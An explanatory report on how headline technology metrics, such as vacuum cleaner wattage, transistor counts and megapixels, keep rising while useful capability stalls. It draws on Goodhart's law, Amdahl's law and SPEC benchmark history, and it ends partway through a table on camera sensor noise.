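# When a headline technology metric keeps climbing while useful capability stalls

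## How a metric and usefulness come apart

People usually follow the progress of a technology through one published number. For processors it was long the number of transistors on a chip, for digital cameras it was megapixels, and for AI systems it is often a score on a standard set of tasks. Such a number is easy to report and compare, and for a while it tends to rise along with the product's usefulness to buyers, but it sometimes keeps rising after the gains in usefulness have slowed or stopped.

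Vacuum cleaners are a small example. European shoppers used to choose a machine by its input power in watts, assuming that more power meant cleaner floors. According to the European Commission's *Vacuum Cleaners*, makers encouraged this by building and advertising ever more powerful models, and average power rose from 1200 watts in 1990 to about 1800 around 2010. Yet Topten (2013), a guide to energy-efficient products, reported measurements in which a machine's declared wattage was unrelated to how well it cleaned. The EU then capped power at 1600 watts from 2014 and 900 from 2017. By 2020 the average had fallen to 700 or 948 watts (the Commission gives both figures), and the Commission found no loss of cleaning performance. Tests by the British consumer group Which?, cited in *New vacuum cleaners* by BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, also found that machines launched since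 2014 still removed dust and debris to a high standard while using much less electricity.

This is good evidence that the extra watts were unnecessary, but weaker evidence about how cleaning changed over time. None of these sources gives a yearly record of dust removal between 1990 and 2010, so cleaning may have improved over those years for other reasons, and we can't tell in which year more watts stopped helping.

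A headline metric is the single number that companies, buyers and the press use to report and compare a technology's progress. For vacuum cleaners, it was watts. Useful capability is what a stated user can get done with the technology, such as removing dust from a carpet, judged without reference to the headline metric. An outcome measure is an independent measurement of useful capability. Examples include a dust-removal test, the fuel a car burns on the road, and the amount of code that a software project's maintainers accept.

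The words "a stated user" matter because useful capability depends on who is using a product and for what. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an international standard, treats usability the same way. It defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals in a specified context, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, and adds that usability in this sense is "not an attribute of a product". The EU's vacuum cleaner label graded cleaning on carpets and hard floors separately, and also covered noise and the dust a machine blows back into the room. Someone with bare floorboards and someone with thick carpets could read it and reasonably disagree about which machine was better. A claim that a technology "has stopped getting more useful" therefore has no definite meaning without a specified user and purpose, and two claims that seem to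 conflict can both be true of the same product if they concern different users or purposes.

### Level gap, slope gap and stall

"The metric overstates usefulness" can mean several things. In a level gap, the metric overstates useful capability by some amount at a given time. In a slope gap, the metric improves faster than useful capability, so the overstatement grows. In a stall, useful capability stops improving, or nearly stops, while the metric still rises. The figures below show the metric and usefulness on one scale for three imaginary technologies over four years.

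| Year | Headline metric | Usefulness, level gap only | Usefulness, slope gap | Usefulness, stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In year 4, every column shows a metric of 100, usefulness of 60 and a gap of 40, but the gap developed differently in each. With a constant level gap, each ten-point rise in the metric still brings the user ten points of benefit, so a sensible buyer just subtracts 40. With a slope gap, the same rise brings five points, and with a stall it brings none. A single snapshot can reveal only a level gap. Detecting a slope gap or a stall requires at least two dated measurements of usefulness, made in the same way. These are often missing because nobody thought to make them while the metric still seemed to be working.

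Watts and grams of dust share no unit, so a level gap between them has no size unless one is converted into the other. Even whether the metric is growing faster can depend on the conversion. Suppose a metric doubles every two years while users save one more hour a week every two years. A chart of percentages shows a slope gap, but a chart that plots only the metric on a logarithmic axis shows two straight lines. If the outcome measure has not hit a ceiling, a claim that usefulness has stalled is easier to defend, because a flat line stays flat under any conversion.

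### When the physical or causal link ends

A metric may track usefulness because the same changes improve both, but only within limits. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the shift beyond those limits a "change in regime" and illustrate it with wind. Wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Someone who had learned the lower rule perfectly would still mispredict wind speed higher up, even with accurate instruments and no one cheating. A similar change largely explains why transistor counts stopped tracking processor speed and megapixel counts stopped tracking picture quality.

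A vacuum cleaner's wattage partly fits the pattern. It measures the power the motor draws, but the amount of dust removed from the carpet also depends on the nozzle, the filter and how full the bag is. Past some point, these other factors limit how much more dust extra power can remove.

### When people optimise the metric

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and a property bust could explain some of this, but that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked offhand, from limited observation, that a statistical pattern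 tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which was about audits of British universities.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. One test is to compare the targeted measure with similar untargeted ones. An oil shock, for example, should disrupt all measures of the money supply alike, so if the targeted one becomes unreliable faster than the others, the targeting itself is a likely cause.

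A metric can diverge from usefulness even when nobody cheats. Suppose a product's score is its usefulness plus some error. Picking the highest scorers favours products with large positive errors as well as useful ones, so the winners are predictably less useful than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the one form of the problem that only a perfect metric could avoid. People can also widen the gap by deliberately responding to the metric. Their example is the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras for the reward. In a milder case, vacuum cleaner makers supplied more watts because buyers paid for them.

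Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study how much damage optimisation does. They use the same simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the metric, G the real goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. They represent optimisation as a rising threshold m, keep only the cases where M is above m, and ask what happens to the average of G among those cases.

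If G and ξ both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances a and b and covariance c, and G varies more than ξ, then for a high bar the average of G is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, the survivors' usefulness is about three-quarters of the bar, so raising the bar by 20 points adds about 15 points of real benefit. This is a slope gap without a stall, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call it "benign". However, the correlation between score and usefulness among the survivors shrinks towards zero as the bar rises, because products that clear a very high bar have nearly equal scores and the small differences between them are mostly noise. A buyer can therefore trust that the leaders are good but learn almost nothing from their order.

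The outcome is worse when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, which means that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The very highest scores then come mainly from error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish two forms of the law. In the weak form, which resembles a stall, further optimisation is useless for the goal, while in the strong form it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of the strong form in which large errors go together with low usefulness, so the average of G sinks towards zero, its minimum, as the metric climbs.

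These models match real technologies only loosely, because they select from a fixed population with an ever stricter filter, whereas engineers build new products every year and can sometimes repair the metric. But they do show that the distribution of errors determines whether optimising a metric slows gains in usefulness, stops them or causes losses. People who see only the metric cannot observe that distribution.

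### When a bottleneck takes over

A metric can also stop reflecting what users get even when it remains accurate, physically sound and free of gaming. This happens when it measures one stage of a longer process and a different stage limits the final output, however fast the measured stage becomes.

In the 1960s, some computer designers expected the big advances to come from joining many processors together. In a classic objection, Amdahl (1967), writing from IBM, argued that about 40 percent of the instructions in production runs went on data housekeeping, that this share had barely changed in ten years, and that the work seemed to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose setting might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Even then, total throughput could reach only five to seven times the sequential rate, no matter how many processors shared the remaining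 work.

Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern form, which in slightly different letters reads

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is the factor by which that part gets faster. If one stage takes three hours of a ten-hour job, then p = 0.3. A tool that does that stage ten times as fast (s = 10) cuts it to 18 minutes. The other seven hours don't change, so the whole job takes 7.3 hours, an overall speed-up of 10/7.3, or about 1.37. A tool a hundred times as fast as the original method would raise the speed-up to 1.42, and an instantaneous one would raise it to 1/(1 − p), or about 1.43. Between the tenfold and hundredfold tools, the headline metric grows by a factor of ten but the overall speed-up grows by only about 4 percent, so the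 user's gain nearly stalls even though every published number is true.

Speedup is limited even when most of a program can run in parallel. Hill and Marty calculate that if 99 percent of a program can run in parallel, it runs 14 times as fast on 16 processor cores as on one, 72 times as fast on 256, and only 91 times as fast on 1,024.

The formula bounds the gain from a faster stage only while the job stays the same. In a note printed with the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel noted that larger problems can shrink the sequential part to almost nothing, so that many processors work very efficiently. People who get a faster tool often take on bigger jobs or rearrange the work around it, which changes p. Amdahl expected engineers to get past bottlenecks eventually, as they had before, but warned against counting on it soon, because "if it were easy they would not have been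 left as bottlenecks."

The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is a bottleneck, the improved stage will still be getting faster when timed by itself, and effort should go to the slow stages. A better metric for the fast stage would not help. If people have been optimising the number, a new metric may help, at least until they optimise that one too.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

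Each of these diagnoses relies on an outcome measure, which can also be wrong. Psychologists faced this problem early. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) starts from the usual way of checking a test, which is to compare its scores with a criterion the tester cares about. For example, an employer may use a block test if it predicts applicants' work, even with no interest in whether they can manipulate blocks. This method works when everyone accepts the criterion, but qualities such as anxiety have no accepted criterion, only various imperfect signs.

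Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl argued that no single correlation can establish it. Their imaginary test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation could fit either a test of anxiety or a test of academic ambition. The investigator then finds that X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. Together, these results support the anxiety interpretation and make the ambition interpretation hard to maintain.

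They also saw that a test can end up better than the criterion that first justified it. People initially trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. It then proved more consistent than touch, a theory of heat explained why, and nobody would now correct a thermometer by touch. So when a headline metric and an outcome measure disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. This is even harder to determine for AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that total scores alone cannot distinguish real gains from gains caused by leaked test questions.

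The vacuum cleaner label had the same problem. Its energy tests used an empty dust container, so they did not measure the machines in conditions as close as possible to actual use. The EU's General Court struck the label down for this reason in 2018, in a case brought by the manufacturer Dyson (General Court of the European Union, *General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling of vacuum cleaners*, 2018).

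### Four dates

This report uses four dates to compare how long the split between a metric and usefulness went unaddressed in different technologies. Onset is when the split begins in the data. The warning date is when an expert first describes it in public. Admission is when a major producer or an official body acts on it in a way that hurts its own interests or the industry's; a speech or a white paper is not enough. Replacement is when another measure becomes the main one people compare.

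A long gap between onset and warning suggests that nobody was measuring usefulness, or that the data arrived late. A long gap between warning and admission suggests that the information existed but the people able to act on it had reasons to wait. Onset is almost always dated in hindsight. The warning date is also biased, because later writers remember the critic who turned out to be right and forget those who warned of a divergence that never happened.

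For vacuum cleaners, two of the dates are fairly firm. Admission came in 2013, when the Commission adopted the power limits and the label. Replacement came in September 2014, when the label became compulsory, although the court's ruling later undid the label requirement and the machines now carry no energy label. The first warning must be older than Topten's paper, which appeared when the rules were already in force. The onset is unknown because there is no series of dust-removal measurements.

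## Transistor counts and single-thread processor speed

Since 1989, computer makers have timed their machines on standard sets of programs and published the results, so anyone can compare the growth in processor speed with the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Until about 2003, speed grew at least as fast as transistor counts. Since then, transistor counts have kept rising, but ordinary programs have gained much less speed from each new chip.

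A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a processor computes by turning large numbers of them on and off. Intel's 4004 of 1971, the first single-chip microprocessor, had 2,300 transistors. By 2012, when *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues) described a database of 790 processors, chips had billions. Engineers call the steady doubling of the count Moore's law, after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore. In Intel's leading processors, each doubling took 1.96 years on average, according to *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), a conference paper by Gelsinger, the company's head of chip architecture.

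A clock signal keeps the switches in step, and clock speed is the number of ticks per second. A 3 GHz chip ticks three billion times a second. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor works through in order, and a core is the part of the chip that does this work. Single-thread performance is how quickly one core finishes one such sequence. For a given program,

running time = instructions × ticks per instruction × seconds per tick.

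A chip can get faster by running more clock cycles per second or by doing more work in each cycle, so clock speed alone can mislead. In *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), the programmer Jeff Preshing rated many chips on one scale. A 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 from February 2004 scored 8.1, and a 1.87 GHz Core 2 Duo from July 2006 scored 11.4. The Core 2 Duo was about 40 percent faster, although its clock speed was about 40 percent lower.

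The user in this case is someone whose program runs as a single thread. In 2004 that meant almost everybody. In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, an article for programmers, Sutter (2004) described the "vast majority" of applications as single-threaded.

### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published rules for shrinking a transistor so that it would switch faster without making the chip hotter. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a post on a blog about software and hardware data, goes through the reasoning. An ideal transistor uses power only while it switches. Each switch charges or empties a tiny store of electric charge, which takes energy proportional to C V², where C is the capacitance (the amount of charge stored per volt) and V is the voltage. If this happens f times a second, the power is proportional to

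C V² f.

Now divide every dimension of the transistor, and the voltage, by k. Capacitance grows with the area of the charged plates and falls with the thickness of the insulation between them, so it changes by (1/k²) / (1/k) = 1/k. The smaller transistor can switch k times as often. Its power therefore changes by

(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k².

Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of its old area, so k² times as many fit in the same space. The two effects cancel, so every square millimetre of the chip gives off as much heat as before. A new generation of manufacturing usually meant k = 1.4, roughly the square root of two, so chip makers got twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, with no extra heat per unit of area.

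The cancellation depends on the voltage falling. If the voltage stays constant, each transistor uses the same power, since (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, but k² times as many transistors fit in the same area. At k = 1.4, power density nearly doubles with every generation.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls by k | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, C | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage squared, V² | 1/k² | 1 |
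| Switching rate, f | k | k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | k² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | k² (about 2) |

Even if the clock speed is also held constant, power per transistor falls by a factor of k while density rises by k², so the heat still grows by a factor of 1.4. To keep it level, designers must slow the clock each generation, leave some transistors idle, or find savings elsewhere. They can still put more transistors on the chip, which is how the count could keep rising after the speed gains had faded.

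Real chips never followed Dennard's scaling rules exactly. Danowitz and colleagues found that makers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for years, because other components used 5 volts and heat was not yet a problem. Once voltages began to fall, they did so roughly with the square root of transistor size, more slowly than Dennard had proposed. Clock speeds rose faster than the rules called for. Power density grew more than 32-fold between Intel's 386, released in 1985, and the chips of 2005. The industry was using up its room for extra heat well before voltages stopped falling.

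### Leakage

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage but not the threshold, the transistor switches slowly, so they have to lower both. But a small current leaks through even when the gate voltage is below the threshold, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, Borkar (1999) calculated how lowering the threshold voltage would affect leakage in Intel's future chips. At 100°C, leakage rises tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold. The threshold was then about 450 millivolts, and Borkar assumed that it would drop by 15 percent per generation. That is a cut of about 68 millivolts, which multiplies leakage by 10 to the power 0.68, or nearly five. The total width of the transistors on a chip was also growing by half each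 generation, so leakage current would increase about 7.5 times. Since the supply voltage would fall by 30 percent, leakage power would rise about fivefold.

Under Dennard's rules, switching power stays constant from one generation to the next. If leakage starts at 1 percent of switching power and grows fivefold each generation, it overtakes switching power after three generations. At that point, lowering the voltage adds more leakage power than it saves in switching power.

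Current also leaked through the insulation under the gate. According to Shape of Code, this leakage became significant once the layer was less than seven atoms thick, and engineers struggled to lower the supply voltage much below 1 volt. A new insulating material, introduced around 2007, let transistors keep shrinking but did not restore the earlier rate of voltage reduction.

### Pollack's rule

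Extra transistors can also speed up a single thread without a faster clock. Designers use them for larger caches (small, fast memories next to the core), for carrying out several instructions at once, and for predicting which instructions will come next. These methods bring diminishing returns. According to Gelsinger, his Intel colleague Fred Pollack observed that, with the same manufacturing technology, a new leading design took up twice the area of its predecessor and ran about 1.4 times as fast. Under Pollack's rule, which generalises this observation, performance grows with the square root of a core's complexity.

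Danowitz and colleagues checked the rule against their database. To isolate the effect of design, they first estimated how each old design would perform if its transistors switched as fast as modern ones. In their fits, performance grew with area to the power 0.46, close to a square root, and with the number of transistors to the power 0.37. The second exponent means that doubling the transistors raises speed by about 29 percent, and that doubling the speed takes about 6.5 times as many transistors.

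The return was poor partly because main memory didn't keep up. Gelsinger noted that processor clocks had become 50 times as fast while the delay in reaching main memory had hardly changed. A read that once took as long as a few instructions now took as long as hundreds. Designers used many of their new transistors for caches that just kept the core from waiting.

Even in the best years, extra transistors alone accounted for less than half of the improvement. Gelsinger estimated that Intel's processor performance grew 75-fold over the 1990s, with designs that used the extra transistors contributing about sixfold. Most of the rest came from transistors that switched faster. Transistor count had been a good guide to speed largely because shrinking transistors increased both, which stopped being true when heat limited the clock speed.

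Pollack's rule also explains why the industry turned to multiple cores. With twice the transistors, a company can build one larger core that runs a single thread perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast, or two copies of the old core, which together do up to twice the work if the software can keep both busy. Once heat was the main constraint, building two cores was far more attractive.

### The SPEC record

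The outcome measure comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit whose members include most of the large chip and computer makers. Its processor tests are compute-heavy programs, mostly taken from real applications, such as a compiler and a chess engine. In the speed tests, a machine's score on each program is a reference machine's running time divided by the tested machine's running time. If the reference machine takes 37,556 seconds and a new one takes 2,956, the new machine scores 12.7. SPECint is the average score over the programs that work mainly with whole numbers. These programs resemble everyday software more than scientific programs do.

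A SPEC score is a much better measure of usefulness than a transistor count, but it is still imperfect, and SPEC advises buyers to test their own applications if they can. Sutter quotes an old industry joke about Intel's Andy Grove and Microsoft's Bill Gates, "Andy giveth, and Bill taketh away". He writes that when chips become ten times as fast, software usually ends up doing ten times as much work, or doing the same work less efficiently. Some of the speed gains that SPEC recorded in the 1990s therefore didn't shorten users' waits.

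In February 2012 Preshing downloaded SPEC's integer results, 5,052 tests of 715 processor models over 17 years, and converted the scores from three versions of the benchmark to a single scale. Newer compilers, the programs that translate source code for the processor, could automatically spread some of the tests over several cores. To limit this effect, Preshing dropped the six test programs that seemed to benefit most and averaged the others, because excluding every result that used the feature would have left none for Intel's Core i3, i5 and i7.

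Preshing then drew a line by eye through the mainstream chips. Between 1996 and 2004 their performance rose 28-fold, or about 52 percent a year. Over the next eight years it rose 4.6-fold, or 21 percent a year. If the old pace had continued, mainstream chips in 2012 would have been six times as fast as they were.

A transistor count that doubles every two years, as Moore's law predicts, grows 16-fold in eight years. Processor speed grew by more than that in the first period, so judging progress by the transistor count would have underestimated the gain. In the second period, it would have overestimated the gain by a factor of about 3.5.

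Preshing did the analysis because two other estimates looked too low. Bill Dally of Nvidia had said in a presentation that growth had turned out to be closer to 5 percent a year, compared with an earlier prediction of 19 percent. Chuck Moore of AMD had shown a graph in which single-thread performance had recently fallen. Preshing found no other source that supported either estimate. He doesn't describe Dally's method, so the reason their estimates differ is uncertain, but the choice of chips probably matters. Intel was responsible for most of the improvement after 2004, and the results changed when Preshing removed its processors from the data. AMD was openly focusing on designs for many threads.

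Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in the standard textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, agree with Preshing about the years both cover. They find that processor speed grew 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003 and 23 percent a year from 2003 to 2011. Growth then slowed to under 12 percent a year until 2015 and to 3.5 percent after that, a rate at which speed would double only every 20 years. Slides by Hennessy (2020) show that the series uses the highest SPECint score of each year, whereas Preshing followed mainstream chips.

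Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) extends the record to 2025 and fits a trend to all the systems tested under each version of the benchmark.

| Series | What it follows | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preshing | Mainstream chips, line drawn by eye | 1996–2004 | 52% |
| | | 2004–2012 | 21% |
| Hennessy and Patterson | Highest score each year | 1986–2003 | 52% |
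| | | 2003–2011 | 23% |
| | | 2011–2015 | under 12% |
| | | from 2015 | 3.5% |
| Shape of Code | All systems tested | 1995 benchmark | 25.9% |
| | | 2000 benchmark | 14.2% |
| | | 2007 benchmark | 13.9% |
| | | 2017 benchmark | 10.5% |

The Shape of Code figures for the early years are about half the others. An average over everything tested depends on the mix of machines as well as the technology. In the 1990s, SPEC's results included expensive workstations that were already far ahead of personal computers, and averaging the two together probably flattened the trend.

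For recent years the disagreement is reversed, with Hennessy and Patterson giving the lower figure. Their 3.5 percent rests on only a few years of data, and they had too few results from the 2017 benchmark to plot. The 10.5 percent covers a longer and later period, but some of it comes from programs that use several cores. True single-thread speed has probably grown by less than 10.5 percent a year since 2017, though 3.5 percent may be too low. Both figures are far below the growth rate of the 1990s. According to Shape of Code, the average desktop of 2025 was over 100 times as fast as that of 1992. The first tenfold gain took about ten years and the second about twenty.

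Hennessy and Patterson note that the fastest results since 2007 all relied on automatic use of several cores, which also complicates their later figures. Some of the gains came from better compilers. Danowitz and colleagues followed one SPEC program, libquantum, which spends most of its time in a single loop. Its score rose 18-fold on unchanged Intel hardware as compilers got better at handling that loop. The 2006 integer benchmark takes the geometric mean of scores on 12 programs, so an 18-fold gain on one of them multiplies the overall score by the twelfth root of 18, an increase of about 27 percent. This is an example of Goodhart's law affecting the outcome measure, since companies had a strong incentive to tune their compilers to a famous test. The effect is too small to explain a 4.6-fold gain, but it would account for more than a year of growth at the rates since 2004.

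The scores also depend less on clock speed than they did when a faster clock was the main reason to buy a new computer. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* analysed 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024. In the fitted model, the full range of clock speeds, from 1.7 to 4.7 GHz, changed the score by only about 22 percent. The range of memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor, changed it by a factor of two. Newer memory tends to come with newer processors, so the bandwidth effect may reflect other improvements.

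The series has a break in May 2026, when SPEC (2026) released a new version of the benchmark and gave its integer speed tests more explicit parallelism so they could use chips with many cores. Testers may choose how many threads to run, so a higher speed score can come from more cores as well as from faster ones. SPEC offers no formula for converting old scores. In November, under its timetable, it stopped accepting results from the 2017 version for publication. SPEC's separate throughput tests still give each copy of a program one thread, so running a single copy is the closest remaining match to the old measurement.

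### The warnings and the cancellations

Borkar, who worked at Intel, gave one of the early public warnings about heat in a 1999 article. A leading processor then consumed about 100 watts. He calculated that if trends in clock speed, chip size and voltage continued, a leading processor would consume about 2,000 watts by 2010, or about 10,000 if voltage stopped falling. Intel's chips had already passed the power density of a kitchen hot plate. Borkar expected power to limit the number of transistors as well as their speed, and he recommended smaller chips, so he was warning about heat more than predicting that transistor counts and performance would stop rising together.

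Gelsinger came closer to that prediction in February 2001. In the paper, he expected Moore's law to hold for at least another decade, but concluded that "business as usual" would not work because the chips would need far too much power. He proposed putting several processors on one chip and making one core handle two threads, which would add about 10 percent to the circuitry and could raise total output by 30 percent or more. The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* reported that in the talk Gelsinger also accepted some of the blame on Intel's behalf, because the company had sacrificed efficiency to reach higher clock speeds.

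Designers had raised clock speeds by dividing the work on each instruction into more and shorter stages, so that less had to happen in each clock cycle. Danowitz and colleagues count two stages in a 386 and more than 30 in the last major Pentium 4 design. They estimate that if clock speeds had risen only as fast as transistor speeds, processors in 2012 would have run at about 500 MHz. Processors were marketed by clock speed, and designers pushed it beyond the point where raising it was an efficient way to make programs run faster.

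Yet Gelsinger ended the same 2001 paper by predicting that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. The transistor forecast held up well, but the clock forecast was too high by a factor of five or more. To explain his confidence, he cited Intel's 1989 prediction of a 250 MHz processor for 2000, which sounded bold at the time but turned out to be much too cautious. After a decade of beating its own forecasts, Intel had good reason to think its engineers would get past this problem too.

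Two years later Intel had lowered its target slightly. LaPedus (2003), in *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors*, reported a roadmap of 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade and named power consumption as the major obstacle. Intel's engineers hoped to use "sleep transistors", which cut off the current to idle parts of a chip. Borkar told reporters that these might reduce total power by 10 to 20 percent. With voltage fixed, one generation of shrinking doubles the power density, and even a 20 percent saving would leave it 60 percent higher.

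The change of course came in May 2004, when Intel dropped Tejas, the planned successor to its then-current Pentium 4, and a related server chip called Jayhawk, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Intel drops products, refocuses on "dual core"* (2004). It brought its dual-core chips forward by 12 to 18 months. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that Intel had also recently announced it would stop marketing processors by clock speed, and that Sun Microsystems had made a similar cancellation a month earlier. *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), the Kurzweil Library's summary of a New York Times article, reports that Intel acknowledged a "thermal wall" and quotes IBM's Bernard Meyerson as saying that "classical scaling is dead."

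In October Intel also cancelled its fastest planned Pentium 4, a 4 GHz model, leaving 3.8 GHz as the top speed. Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* described this as the end of a 25-year run in which the company's clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold. Intel's shares fell 2.3 percent.

Sutter explained the consequences to programmers in December. Clock speeds had leveled off sharply around the start of 2003, while transistor counts kept climbing. The old trend had pointed to a 10 GHz chip by early 2005. For decades, programs had run faster whenever users bought a new computer, without any effort from their programmers. Sutter argued that most programs would now need substantial redesign to benefit from new chips.

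The split therefore began in about 2003. Other dates are defensible. Danowitz and colleagues place the power limit at roughly 2005, and Shape of Code dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007. Experts warned of the problem before it appeared in the performance data, in 1999 if a general warning about heat counts and in 2001 if it doesn't. The admission came in 2004, about a year after the split began.

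That delay was short, partly because an overheating chip is hard to overlook and the people who first saw the problem worked for the company that had to fix it. IBM and Sun were already working on multicore designs in 2001, so Intel had an alternative to adopt and competitors who might reach the market first. Even so, Intel kept its 10 to 20 GHz roadmap for at least two years after its own architecture chief said the usual approach would fail.

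From 2004, Intel's marketing used model numbers instead of clock speed, but no single figure replaced the transistor count as the public measure of progress in chips.

### Work that can use many cores

Single-thread speed kept improving, but more slowly. After allowing for clock speed and cache size, Danowitz and colleagues found gains from each new generation of core designs up to 2011. Designers had, for example, moved the memory controller onto the chip and added execution units. For a user with a single-threaded program, most of the period after 2003 is a slope gap. The closest thing to a stall is the growth of 3.5 percent a year that Hennessy and Patterson report from 2015. By then transistors were also shrinking more slowly, so part of the change was in the transistor count itself.

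Users whose work divides easily did much better. A computer that handles thousands of separate bank transactions can give a different one to each core. Gelsinger expected performance on such work to grow almost in proportion to chip area, instead of with its square root. Graphics chips go further by applying the same simple arithmetic to many pixels at once, and their designers can turn extra transistors into more arithmetic units without making any unit more complex. Neural networks need similar arithmetic, so AI developers adopted graphics chips.

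The consumer test Geekbench 5 gives a rough idea of the difference. Intel's Core i5-670, a dual-core desktop chip from 2010, scores about 500 using one core and 1,150 using both. The Core i9-13900K, Intel's top desktop chip of 2022, scores about 2,240 using one core and 25,400 using all 24. That is a 4.5-fold gain for one thread and a 22-fold gain for many. The comparison favors the newer chip, which cost more, had more cores and could draw over three times as much power, but most of these advantages raise the multi-core score far more than the single-core score.

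Most programs can run only partly in parallel. Sutter warned that two 3 GHz cores are not equivalent to a 6 GHz processor, because the cores have to coordinate and a single-threaded program can use only one of them. Amdahl's law implies that the part of a job that has to run in sequence also limits the total gain. Hennessy and Patterson give this limit as one reason for the slowdown after 2011.

The power limit remained when designers moved to multiple cores. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, estimates that a server processor with a 170-watt power budget can use about 100 watts for its cores. Split among 16 or 32 cores, that leaves 3 to 6 watts each, about the same as a core gets in a thin laptop. The power budget per core had hardly changed in a decade.

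## Megapixels and image quality

From the late 1990s, camera makers advertised digital cameras by the megapixel, much as chip makers advertised processors by clock speed. At first, more megapixels meant better pictures. By 2004 critics were complaining that small cameras were gaining pixels but not quality, and some later argued that the extra pixels made pictures worse. The complaint that quality wasn't improving has held up better than the claim that extra pixels reduced it.

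A camera's sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells called pixels, and a megapixel is a million of them. During an exposure, each pixel turns the light that reaches it into electric charge, which the camera records as a number. In most cameras, every pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. The pixel count is therefore the number of samples the camera takes of a scene. It does not measure how accurate those samples are or how sharp an image the lens projects on to the sensor.

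Image quality includes detail, noise, dynamic range and colour. Noise is the random speckle that shows most in dim light. Dynamic range is the span from the darkest to the brightest tones a camera can record in one picture, and colour quality depends on how many shades it can distinguish. The pixel count directly affects only detail, and detail rises more slowly than the count. Doubling the pixels on a sensor puts only 41 percent more in each row, so the number of fine stripes it can record across the picture rises by at most 41 percent.

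The user here takes family pictures with a compact camera, often indoors, and views them on a screen or in prints up to about A4. That person badly needed more pixels in 1997, when a typical model recorded 640 by 480, or 0.3 megapixels, but the need had a limit. In an analysis of camera test data from early 2011, Peter van den Hamer estimated that a good A4 print takes about 5 megapixels and an A3 print, twice the size, about 10.

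### Photon noise and diffraction

Light arrives as separate particles, photons, at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the actual number varies from one exposure to the next by about √N. Its signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

N / √N = √N.

A pixel that catches 100 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, and one that catches 10,000 has a ratio of 100. In *Digital Cameras*, first published in 2005, Clark found that even a small Canon compact followed this square-root rule whenever a pixel caught more than about 10 photons. Better electronics could do little to reduce this noise because it comes from the light itself.

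The other limit is diffraction. Light spreads slightly as it passes through the lens opening, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small disc with a diameter of

2.44 × wavelength × f-number.

The f-number is the focal length of the lens divided by the width of its opening, so a high f-number means a relatively small opening.

The table applies both rules to a "1/2.5-inch" sensor, a common size in compact cameras. Despite its name, the sensor measures only 5.76 by 4.29 millimetres, or about 25 mm². The figures are for green light with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

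| | 6 megapixels | 12 megapixels |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a pixel | 2.0 micrometres | 1.4 micrometres |
| Light per pixel | 1 | 1/2 |
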